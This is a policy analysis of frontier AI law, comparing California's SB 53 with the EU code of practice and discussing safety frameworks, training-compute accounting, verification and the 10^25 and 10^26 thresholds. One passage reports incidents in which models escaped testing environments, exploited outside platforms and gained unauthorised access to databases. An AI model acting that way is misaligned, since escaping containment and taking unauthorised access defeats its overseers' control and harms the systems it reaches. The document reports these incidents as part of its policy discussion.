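A prescriptive rule makes sense when the regulator knows which precaution works, and an outcome-based rule makes sense when the regulator can measure the hazard. When neither condition holds and companies know more than legislators do, legislators tend to require companies to write their own safety plans. This is the situation in much of frontier AI, though not all of it. Even California's SB 53 contains some prescriptive duties, such as the 15-day deadline for reporting a critical safety incident.

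### How California enforces a developer's own plan

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run a trial with novices before each release, and to add filters against biological misuse if the novices do too well. The developer then skips the trial to meet a launch date, and an employee reports it. The attorney general can sue the developer for departing from its framework, without proving that the model was dangerous or that anyone was harmed. If the developer also stated publicly that it had run the trial, that would be a separate violation, because the Act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith.

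Several parts of the Act discourage a developer from writing a weak framework. The developer must describe its approach to every subject the Act lists, including its thresholds for catastrophic risk, so it can't leave out biological weapons. According to the bill text hosted by the law firm Sidley, it must also describe how it incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. Customers, journalists and rivals can read the framework. If the developer materially changes it, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

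None of these provisions sets a minimum level of safety. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. Moses (2026) also finds in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that no California law sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

This gives developers an incentive to make vague promises. A company that promises a trial with 100 people and runs one with 60 has broken its framework and risks a penalty of up to $1 million, while one that promises "appropriate testing" and gives its model a short quiz has probably complied. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise taking the numbers out. The attorney general could argue that a sufficiently vague document fails to describe the developer's approach, but that would be much harder to win than a case about a specific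 broken promise.

The 30-day rule also has a gap, because the 30 days start when the framework changes. A developer can loosen its framework first and tell the public up to a month later. Anthropic's own policy does not allow this delay.

### How the European code of practice works

The EU also has companies write plans, but it can judge those plans against a duty in the AI Act. Article 55 requires companies to evaluate their models and reduce systemic risks, though it doesn't specify how to test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, supplies much of the missing detail.

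The code's safety chapter names four kinds of risk that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A signatory writes a framework, defines tiers of risk, decides which tiers are acceptable and explains why. It then sends the AI Office a report on each model, normally before putting the model on the market.

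Signing the code is voluntary. A signatory may use the code to show that it meets the Act's duties until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Following a harmonised standard would give a company more protection, because it would create a legal presumption of compliance on every point the standard covers, which the code does not. Signing still has practical benefits, because the Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories keep to the code, and the Act requires it to take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

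A company that doesn't sign the code has the same duties. It must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", and the Commission decides whether they are good enough. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a company compare its measures with the code's and explain the gaps, and warns that the company may receive more requests for information. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, so it has to show compliance this way.

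For biological weapons, the European arrangement gives developers less discretion than California's. A signatory still defines its own tiers, but if it set a threshold too high for any plausible model to reach, the AI Office could find that it had failed to assess and mitigate the risk, even if it had followed its own framework. In California, developers have no comparable duty outside their frameworks that the attorney general could enforce.

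### Where the policy reports disagree

Three reports from the autumn of 2026 disagree about how far the law should go beyond plans. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, John Bailey argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. That argument is compatible with stricter rules later, once legislators know what to put in them.

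*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, starts from the same uncertainty. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench ineffective policies, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. According to the report, SB 53 eases the dilemma by producing evidence. Developers, who hold much of the expertise, design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the companies' claims about risk and whether the practices work. The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the academics' report that led to SB 53.

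Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also want California to build up its capacity for evaluation, get enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. One of them has since moved to Cal OES, the office that receives reports under SB 53, and another to Anthropic, which has to comply with the law. The report therefore draws on people close to the law's operation, some of whom now have a stake in how it works.

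California's Government Operations Agency published the third report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report's main recommendation is that the state, rather than the companies, should set baseline standards. Companies would also have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. The announcement also proposes powers to shut down a dangerous model and cap recursive self-improvement.

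The agency and the Carnegie team cite similar events. The governor's announcement refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues point to models that found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to databases. They treat these events as a reason to gather better evidence and strengthen verification, while the agency thinks the events already justify minimum standards. The incidents show that some developers' containment failed, but they are weaker evidence about what a standard for biological weapons should include, since they involved a different danger.

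The Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026) collects reactions to the report, all from supporters. AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside auditing of AI, welcomed the pairing of government-defined minimum standards with independent checks. It also agreed that heavy spending on AI research should be enough to make a company a large frontier developer, whatever its revenue. That would cover well-funded start-ups that now face lighter rules under SB 53. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project describes giving the state authority to create minimum standards, which suggests that officials would write most of the content later. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work quickly with the legislature from January to put "robust standards" into law.

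### Can checking make up for a missing standard?

People who favour transparency reasonably argue that even if a company's self-written rules are empty, publishing them at least shows legislators which company wrote them. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* presents disclosure as a way to build the information that future AI policy will need. This works only if readers can compare the disclosures. If one company reports a trial with novices, another a multiple-choice score and a third that its experts were satisfied, a legislator learns little about which model is safer.

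Verification can expose false claims, but it doesn't set a minimum safety standard. Suppose an independent tester finds that a developer's filters let through 30% of dangerous biological requests. Under SB 53, that would be a failure to comply only if the developer's framework promised better. The test might also show that the developer had misled the public, but a developer that had openly promised little would have neither broken its framework nor misled anyone.

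*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, similarly describes the state laws as leaving developers "grading their own homework". It calls for something like a crash test for AI products, separate from any audit of whether a company kept its word. Under the proposal, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, would set the acceptable level of risk with security agencies and outside experts, so a developer could not pass by lowering its own target.

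### Would fixed rules go out of date?

Critics raised this objection to SB 1047, the vetoed California bill. According to a Carnegie Endowment (2025) analysis, they argued that a threshold nobody could update to include other measures might eventually cover routine AI development while missing smaller models with dangerous abilities. A fixed test could also become outdated. If a law had required the quick biology tests that Anthropic's models now mostly pass, an inspector would learn very little from the results.

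The computer scientist Ion Stoica makes the broader objection in Fortune (2026) that a regulator who relies on tests before release would have to foresee every harmful task, every tool and every setting in which someone might use a model, including tools that don't yet exist. He proposes a safety management system built around continuous evaluation in real use. This is a strong argument against treating a test as a certificate that a model is safe in general, but it has less force against a narrow minimum standard. Regulators can require a test for help with biological weapons without foreseeing every use of a model, and they can also require monitoring after release.

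Legislators can also avoid much of the ageing problem by keeping the details out of the statute. The law could require a test for biological misuse with the model's safeguards switched off, and let an agency update the tasks and pass marks by regulation. Amending a statute is slow. Moses notes that California bills ordinarily take effect the following January, and that speeding one up needs a two-thirds vote or another special route. An agency can usually move faster, though perhaps still not fast enough, since few public bodies revise technical rules as often as Anthropic revised its policy in 2026.

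A rule that is somewhat out of date may still be useful if it is only a minimum. An old test takes time and may catch few problems, but it does no great harm as long as the developer can run better tests too. The danger is greater if passing the old test protects the developer from liability or further questions, because the developer then has less reason to look for problems the test misses.

### Are there any standards to adopt?

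The AI researcher Joshua Achiam raised a more practical objection in June 2026, that few technical standards are ready for a law to adopt. A law can't hold developers to a standard for biological testing until someone has written one. The EU's experience supports the objection, since its code of practice exists partly to fill the gap until a harmonised standard is ready. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules, points out that governments also disagree about key definitions and scope.

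One answer is to create a body to write the standards. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that the US government help launch one. California has begun something similar with SB 813, a law Newsom signed in 2026 on independent organisations that verify AI systems. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill described a state commission that would write two sets of standards for assessing AI. The advanced set would reflect emerging best practice. The minimum set would test whether a system meets California's existing legal requirements, which for biological weapons come mostly from the developer's own framework, so it would add little until the legislature passed a substantive rule. Using these organisations is also voluntary, and Moses reports that the criteria for designating them are not due until 1 May 2027.

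*Regulatory Markets* argues that governments lack the technical knowledge to write good rules, while the industry bodies that have this knowledge lack democratic authority. It proposes that governments set the outcomes they want and that private regulators, under government oversight, work out how companies should reach them. The proposal builds on earlier work by Gillian Hadfield, who was also one of the four outside experts who advised on California's November report. Dividing the work this way could bring in expertise that a state agency doesn't have. The government would still have to decide how much help with a biological weapon is too much, and there is no agreed number for that.

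Other parts of a standard are easier to set. A legislature could already require every developer to test for biological misuse with safeguards removed, to state how many people took part and for how long, to keep the records, and to let an outsider repeat some of the tests. Officials could write those rules without knowing the right limit on uplift, the amount by which a model improves someone's chance of completing a harmful task. The rules would also make developers' frameworks easier to compare, which the case for transparency depends on. Developers would still choose the limit for now, but they would have to publish it and report results that others could check.

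Moses expects any binding standard from California to face federal resistance as well, because a Justice Department task force on AI litigation already targets the state's laws.

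## How is training compute counted and reported?

Whether any of the four laws covers a model depends mainly on how many operations its developer used to train it. Developers estimate this number either from the size of the model and its training data or from the chips they used and how long those ran. So far, authorities have mostly had to accept these estimates without verifying them.

### Estimating from the model or from the chips

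To estimate from the model, a developer needs the number of parameters (the model's weights) and the number of tokens, the short pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations each. This gives a simple rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

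Training a model with 400 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13), or 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

The word "active" matters because many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. If this model had 2 trillion parameters in total, using that number by mistake would give an estimate of 3.6 × 10^26, five times too high and well over the American threshold. The rule is also approximate. It leaves out some of the computation that relates each token to earlier ones, so it undercounts when a developer trains a model on very long documents.

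To estimate from the hardware, the developer multiplies four numbers:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time in seconds

Suppose 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, run for 90 days at 40% of that peak. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the run uses about 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Chips fall short of their peak because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

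If both examples described the same training run, the hardware estimate would be about 14% lower than the other. The 40% is the least certain input, and raising it to 46% would close the gap. Nvidia's H100 has a peak speed about twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so a developer that uses the wrong peak will be off by about a factor of two, even if the percentage is right.

The two methods can give different totals even without mistakes. Developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later, which can make the chips perform up to a third more operations than the model-based rule gives. In the example, that would raise the total from 7.2 × 10^25 to as much as 9.6 × 10^25 operations. SB 53 does not specify whether the repeated operations count.

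### What to add to the first training run

The examples so far cover only pretraining. Developers then fine-tune the model on a smaller set of chosen examples. Reinforcement learning uses compute both to generate the model's attempts at tasks and to train on them. Developers also train on synthetic data, which is text that another model wrote. The table adds invented but plausible amounts of compute for each of these to the 400-billion-parameter model.

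| Stage | Assumed amount | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 30 trillion tokens | 6 × 400 billion × 30 trillion | 7.2 × 10^25 |
| Fine-tuning | 50 billion tokens | 6 × 400 billion × 50 billion | 0.01 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 6 trillion tokens of attempts, all used for learning | (2 + 6) × 400 billion × 6 trillion | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| Writing synthetic data | 8 trillion tokens from a model with 1 trillion active parameters | 2 × 1 trillion × 8 trillion | 1.6 × 10^25 |
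| Total | | | 10.7 × 10^25 |

The total is just above the American threshold of 10^26. Without the compute used to generate the synthetic data, it would be 9.1 × 10^25, just below the threshold. A company could therefore have to publish a report on this model under California law, but only if the law counts compute used by a different model.

A developer that buys synthetic text from a competitor's model usually doesn't know how many active parameters that model has, so it can only guess how many operations it took to generate the text.

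Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher", is harder still to count. It gives the student abilities that would otherwise have taken far more compute. Suppose a student with 20 billion parameters learns from 10 trillion tokens, and the 400-billion-parameter model, as teacher, processes each token once. The student's own training takes 1.2 × 10^24 operations. The teacher's work on those tokens brings the total to 9.2 × 10^24, still below even the European threshold. Including the teacher's own training would put the student above 10^26, but it would also put every other model distilled from that teacher above 10^26, however weak.

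### How the European and Californian counts differ

The EU has published far more detail than California on how to count training compute, much of it in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines don't bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

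| Question | EU | California, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Which operations count? | Floating-point operations | Integer and floating-point operations |
| Which stages count? | Activities meant to improve the model's capabilities, including pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning | The original training run, plus the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes |
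| How may a developer estimate? | From the hardware or from the model | No method given |
| How large an error is acceptable? | 30% | No figure given |
| When does a company that modifies someone else's model take on the developer's duties? | As a guide, when it uses more than a third of the original training compute | When it uses more than 10^26 operations itself |

*California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) confirms that California's count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. The statute doesn't mention synthetic data. A lawyer could argue that generating it is part of the "original training run", but a company at 9.1 × 10^25 operations would have a good case that it isn't. In the EU, a recital of the AI Act (an explanatory passage that helps courts interpret the law) explicitly names synthetic data generation.

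California counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones (McGuireWoods, *California's First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements*, 2025). Otherwise, a developer could leave some operations out of its count by switching part of its training to integer arithmetic. The rule makes little difference while most training uses floating-point numbers.

According to Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General Purpose AI Models*, providers must keep records of how they made their estimate, which has to be accurate to within 30%. That margin is sensible given the uncertainties above, but it means that for any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the true figure could be on either side of the threshold. For example, a company that estimates 9 × 10^24 could have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25.

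The Commission also treats a model as the same model from the start of its large pretraining run through all its provider's later changes. A company therefore can't restart the compute count by giving an update a new name. The Commission mentions distillation as one reason it is hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. A student model that a company distils from its own large model might count as part of that model, but the guidelines don't clearly settle this.

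Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a company modifying another company's model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the modifier can't know or estimate the original figure, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

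For the example model, a third of the pretraining compute alone is 2.4 × 10^25 operations. A company could use 2 × 10^25 operations to modify the model and stay below the guide figure, while a company that used the same amount to train a new model would face the full duties for systemic risk. The rule spares the many businesses that adapt models for ordinary purposes, but it is a poor guide to danger because very little fine-tuning can remove a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

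### Who must report a compute figure

Of the four laws, only the EU's has a clear duty to send the authorities an estimate of training compute.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who reports | What they report about compute | To whom and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Providers whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP or will do so | The estimate and how they made it | The Commission, within two weeks |
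| US executive order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; owners of very large computing clusters | Training activities; each cluster's location and total computing power | The federal government, on an ongoing basis |
| US Commerce Department proposal of September 2024 | Never made final | As under the executive order | Current training runs and clusters, and those planned for the next six months | The Commerce Department, every quarter |
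| California, SB 53 | In force | Nobody | No figure required | Not applicable |

In the EU, the two-week notification period starts when the model crosses the threshold or when the provider learns that it will, whichever comes first. The Commission expects companies to estimate the total before the large pretraining run begins, reasoning that they reserve computing power well in advance. The developer of the example model would therefore have to notify the Commission before training started. It would give the figure to two significant digits and describe its method, including any approximations. A company whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep monitoring its compute use and notify the Commission if the forecast changes.

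A provider can argue in its notification that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute, but the duties continue while the Commission decides. The provider can't rely on its safeguards in this argument, because the Commission regards them as a way of managing the risk. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can itself designate the model as posing systemic risk and fine the provider.

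The AI Act also requires documentation for ordinary general-purpose models, including the compute and energy used in training. As a guide, the Commission considers a model general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. The AI Office can request this documentation, which covers many models far below the systemic-risk threshold.

The American executive order covered models and also computing clusters with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations a second and networking faster than 100 gigabits a second. The cluster rule could have helped officials spot undeclared training, but its threshold was high: reaching 10^20 would take 100,000 of the chips in the example. The example's 20,000 chips would have fallen below the threshold, yet at 40% of peak they could perform 10^26 operations in under five months.

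The Commerce Department's proposal would have required these reports every quarter and given companies 30 days to answer follow-up questions. It would also have raised the networking threshold to 300 gigabits a second. The department had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that the order showed that compute reporting is administratively workable, but not whether the reports would be accurate if companies had reason to cheat. Because quarterly reporting never began, the order is only modest evidence that such reporting is workable.

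None of the documents and reports that Singer and Phillips-Robins list under California's SB 53 includes a compute figure. A developer in California therefore counts its own training compute and decides whether the law covers its model. If it concludes that the law doesn't, it has no duty to explain why. The disclosure statements in New York and Illinois cover owners and contact persons rather than compute.

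### What could verify the figures

Outsiders can't work out training compute from a finished model. Someone with the weights can count the parameters but can't see how many tokens the developer used, and outsiders don't have the weights for most leading models. The developer holds the rest of the information and often treats it as a trade secret. Ansari finds that the EU, the UK and, under the executive order, the United States all relied on companies' own figures and had no independent technical means of checking them.

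The most direct check would be for an inspector to read the training logs. Suppose they show 500,000 training steps with 60 million tokens in each, or 30 trillion tokens in total. The inspector can put that total into the rule for the model and compare the result with the hardware estimate. A dishonest developer would have to falsify both sets of records consistently. The inspector could also take a saved copy of the half-trained model, rerun a short stretch of the declared training and check whether the result matches the next saved copy. Several proposals for international AI agreements include such reruns, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Logs and reruns work well for declared training, but an inspector also needs a way to detect training the developer left out.

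Cloud companies' billing records can help with that. In the hardware example, a cloud company would bill for 43.2 million chip-hours. At full speed, the chips could perform 1.6 × 10^26 operations in that time, so they would have to achieve 64% of their peak to pass the American threshold of 10^26. Large training runs normally achieve less than that, so an official could conclude from the bill alone that this run probably stayed below the threshold. But the bill wouldn't show whether the customer used the chips for training, or whether it rented more from another company.

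Software can partly make up for this. Ansari describes programs that recognise AI training from signals such as power use and network traffic, with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Researchers obtained that result in cooperative conditions and have not systematically tested the programs against customers who disguise their work. Cloud records are also of little use where a developer owns its data centres, because the developer keeps the records itself.

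Chip sales records cover both owned and rented hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by the research group Epoch AI that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But the owner is often not the user. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes separate estimates of how much computing power five leading developers use, because some of them rent most of their chips.

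Such totals can't show whether a particular model crossed a threshold. A developer with a million chips like those in the example could perform more than 10^28 operations in a year, so a run of 10^26 would be less than 1% of that total. Chip records are more useful for checking that a company has accounted for all of its computing power.

Power use has a similar limitation. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but Ansari points out that electricity use alone can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Chips that securely count their own operations would provide better evidence. The H100 already has counters, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and the chip's owners can get at them through its built-in software. Ansari cites an estimate that tamper-resistant versions would take 18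 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

A state could check its own developers without waiting for new chips by requiring them to keep training logs and having an inspector compare these with cloud bills, purchase records and electricity use. A large company would then need many employees and suppliers to help it hide a major run. The lack of such chips is a much bigger obstacle to a treaty between rival governments, because they could order their companies to cooperate in hiding a run.

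### Reporting how a company divides its compute

Even a verified training-compute figure for each model would omit much of a developer's work. Companies run thousands of experiments that never become part of a released model, and they use existing models to write code and test ideas for the next one. Some developers and legislators therefore want companies to report how they divide all their compute among research, safety and serving customers.

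Anthropic published figures of this kind on 17 September 2026, days after its chief executive called for leading developers to coordinate on slowing down. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026).

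Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to the stock market filing it made before its share sale. Most of this went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). If research took two thirds of the total, for example, 6% of research compute would be 4% of all compute. The two sources cover different periods and use different units, so they can't be combined exactly.

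The 6% figure comes from a single week, which is a small sample, and Anthropic decided which projects counted as safety. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to give outside evaluators enough access to monitor such figures. Until those evaluators are monitoring them, the 6% is useful to know, but outsiders can't easily compare it with another company's figure.

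Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a common accounting method in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. A company would log every job on its chips, recording the chip type, the hours used, the person or account responsible, and the model or data involved. It would convert the hours on different chips into a single unit, such as hours on an H100. It would then classify each job, using AI and human reviewers, and estimate how much of its hardware stood idle.

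The main distinction is between work that improves AI capabilities and work that doesn't. Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities work if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also helps safety. A project that makes a model follow instructions more reliably would probably count as capabilities work, although its developer might sincerely call it safety research. They accept that many cases will be unclear.

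In an invented example of a finished report, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research, 19% to serving customers, 4% to programs that screen for misuse and 4% to other research, while 7% is idle. The last 2% serves customers whose conversations the company later uses for training. Reporting that share separately prevents a company from counting the collection of training data as simply serving customers.

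Dean and Larsen suggest that companies publish a report every two weeks, checked by an outside auditor. Each report would include an estimated error rate, the conversion rates between chips, and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company did not list under capabilities. They want companies to put the reports in their SB 53 frameworks at first, and later in financial disclosures or another channel with real liability, so that executives have a reason to check the numbers. They don't think the basic method would hold up against a company determined to cheat, for instance by labelling capabilities research as something else or leaving out compute on another company's chips. They argue that stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6%.

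California's pending SB 27 would require developers to report each month how they split their compute between reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Officials would need this information to enforce the bill's proposed cap on research compute. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), of the AI Futures Project, write in *Analyzing SB 27* that the reports would also cover the capabilities of each developer's models and surveys of its staff. The AI Futures Project is a research group that supports the bill and advised one of its sponsors.

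They nevertheless find serious weaknesses in its accounting. The bill counts operations but lets each developer choose how to measure them, which can greatly change the result. Suppose a company uses half its chips for research at 40% of their peak speed and the other half to serve customers at 10%. Research then accounts for 80% of the operations the chips actually perform, but 50% of those they could perform at full speed. A company facing a cap would prefer the second measure, and the bill as introduced does not rule it out.

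Independent verification would not start until 1 October 2028, a year and a half after the cap is due to take effect. Lifland and colleagues note that the regulator would have no auditing power of its own in the meantime. Only developers that have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past year would have to report. Only spending on models above 10^25 FLOP counts towards the $1 billion, so a company might avoid the duty by moving research to smaller models. Officials would still need an accurate compute count for each model to apply the bill.

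## Where do the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds come from, and do they still work?

An accurate compute count is useful only if the threshold is set at a sensible level. Officials settled on both numbers in late 2023, when GPT-4 was the best-known frontier model, and neither has changed since. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of the models that advanced the frontier in 2026 fell below the American threshold of 10^26.

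### Why legislators chose compute

A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, so a law can apply while the company still has time to prepare. Test results don't exist until there is a model to test, and they depend on how hard the testers tried.

High compute is also expensive. Suppose the chip from the earlier examples, running at 40% of a peak of 10^15 operations a second, rents for $2 an hour. Reaching 10^26 operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs roughly $140 million, while reaching 10^25 costs about $14 million. A high threshold therefore leaves out universities, hobbyists and most start-ups, so the rules don't need to list them as exceptions.

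Compute used to be a fairly good guide to capability. By outside estimates, training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations in 2020 and training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 in 2023, and GPT-4 was far more capable. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, defends using compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer study. It also recommends that regulators update the thresholds and add other measures as the technology changes.

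In *Beyond FLOPs*, the lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn point out that compute is only one input to a model. Better data or a better training method can produce the same ability with fewer operations.

### Where the two numbers came from

The now-revoked executive order of October 2023 introduced the 10^26 threshold. This was about five times the estimated compute of GPT-4, so it targeted the next generation of models. The order also set a much lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Officials meant both numbers to be temporary, as Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn note, but never replaced them.

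The EU set its 10^25 threshold to cover models that already existed. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, had no compute threshold. Negotiators added one after ChatGPT appeared, and in December 2023 the Commission said that it covered GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The Commission later said that the capabilities of models above the threshold "are not yet well enough understood".

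The tenfold gap between the two thresholds thus reflects which models each government had in mind more than a disagreement about danger. Neither government published evidence that serious risk begins at its threshold, and Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn find that neither explained why it chose that number.

California's SB 53 then reused the executive order's threshold of 10^26 operations, as Brookings notes. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* names former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt among those who recommended it. New York's legislature first passed a more complex test, which covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in compute, as well as models distilled from them. The 2026 amendments replaced this test with California's definition.

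Since January 2025, a Treasury rule has banned certain American investments in Chinese AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, or 10^24 if the training data is mainly biological. The rule also requires notification of some investments in systems trained with more than 10^23 operations.

### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer gave the clearest evidence so far that the American threshold misses important models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, many of them considerably less. Kaplan also wrote that some of them had advanced the frontier, and that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high.

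Jared Kaplan, who helped write the 2020 research showing how predictably models improve with more training compute, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. He still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

The disclosure gives no compute figure for any named model. Its claim is only about "most" models, so the strongest ones could be above the threshold. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, reports a clarification on social media that the count includes reinforcement learning. The commenter Vladimir Nesov thinks the statement is consistent with larger totals for Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and guesses that Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26.

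It is also unclear whether Anthropic counted the compute used to generate synthetic data or to train larger teacher models. Counting either could put a model over the threshold.

A model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier model under California law, even if it is the most capable in the world, so its developer does not have to publish a report on it. Anthropic publishes reports on its models anyway. Anthropic would still need a safety framework if it had trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold. A rival that kept every model below 10^26 would not need to publish reports or have a framework.

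These figures come from Anthropic, which wants a lower American threshold, and disclosing them helps justify one. But outsiders have no better figures, because they had been estimating Claude's compute from indirect clues such as prices and speed.

### How quickly efficiency gains move the line

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to estimate how fast algorithms improve. Benchmarks usually become too easy within a few years, which makes it hard to compare old models with new ones. The team built a statistical model that puts benchmarks and AI models on one scale, even if the AI models never took the same tests. Researchers can then compare how much compute it took to reach the same score at different times. The team estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

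At that rate, if a certain level of ability takes 10^26 operations today, the amount needed after *t* years is:

compute needed = 10^26 ÷ 6^*t*

If the compute needed to train a given model falls sixfold each year, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP would need only 10^25, the European threshold, about 15 months later (log 10 ÷ log 6 ≈ 1.29 years).

The result depends heavily on the rate. Reason Foundation uses a much slower rate, doubling every 16 months, which matches an older estimate for image-recognition models.

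| Time passed | Compute needed if efficiency improves sixfold a year | Compute needed if efficiency doubles every 16 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5.9 × 10^25 |
| 2 years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| 3 years | 4.6 × 10^23 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Time to reach 10^25 | 15 months | 53 months |

The faster estimate is more recent and covers general-purpose models, so it is probably the better guide. It is still an average, so not every developer will achieve it. Part of the gain may come from training on text written by larger models, which a newcomer may not have. Other gains come from designs that anyone can copy once they are public. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn cite Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens.

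To keep its threshold at the level of ability that 10^26 operations would have produced in October 2023, California would have to lower it thirty-eight months later to about 3 × 10^23 at the sixfold rate, or about 2 × 10^25 at the slower rate. At $2 a chip-hour, 3 × 10^23 operations cost around half a million dollars, which many university departments could afford.

So whether efficiency gains should lower the threshold depends on the law's purpose. If the law is meant to cover every model that could help someone make a biological weapon, the threshold has to fall as training such a model takes less compute, and it will eventually cover a very large number of developers. But if the purpose is to monitor the companies most likely to reach a new dangerous ability first, the threshold should track how much compute those companies use, and may have to rise. *The California Report on Frontier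 AI Policy* advises policymakers to decide what outcome they want before designing a threshold.

California's legislature seems to have had the leading companies in mind when it wrote SB 53. In a finding in the bill, reproduced by AGORA, it accepted that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and it left them for later legislation.

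### Reinforcement learning and compute at run time

Efficiency gains reduce the compute every developer needs to reach a given ability, while two other changes make it harder to compare models that used the same amount of compute.

One problem is the growth of reinforcement learning. Both the EU and California count the computation used for it, but an operation used for reinforcement learning can have a very different effect from one used for pretraining. For example, two developers could each use 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model. The first might use nearly all of them on predicting text, while the second uses a quarter of them to let the model practise programming and hacking tasks with automatic marking. The second model would probably be better at hacking, but both count the same towards a compute threshold.

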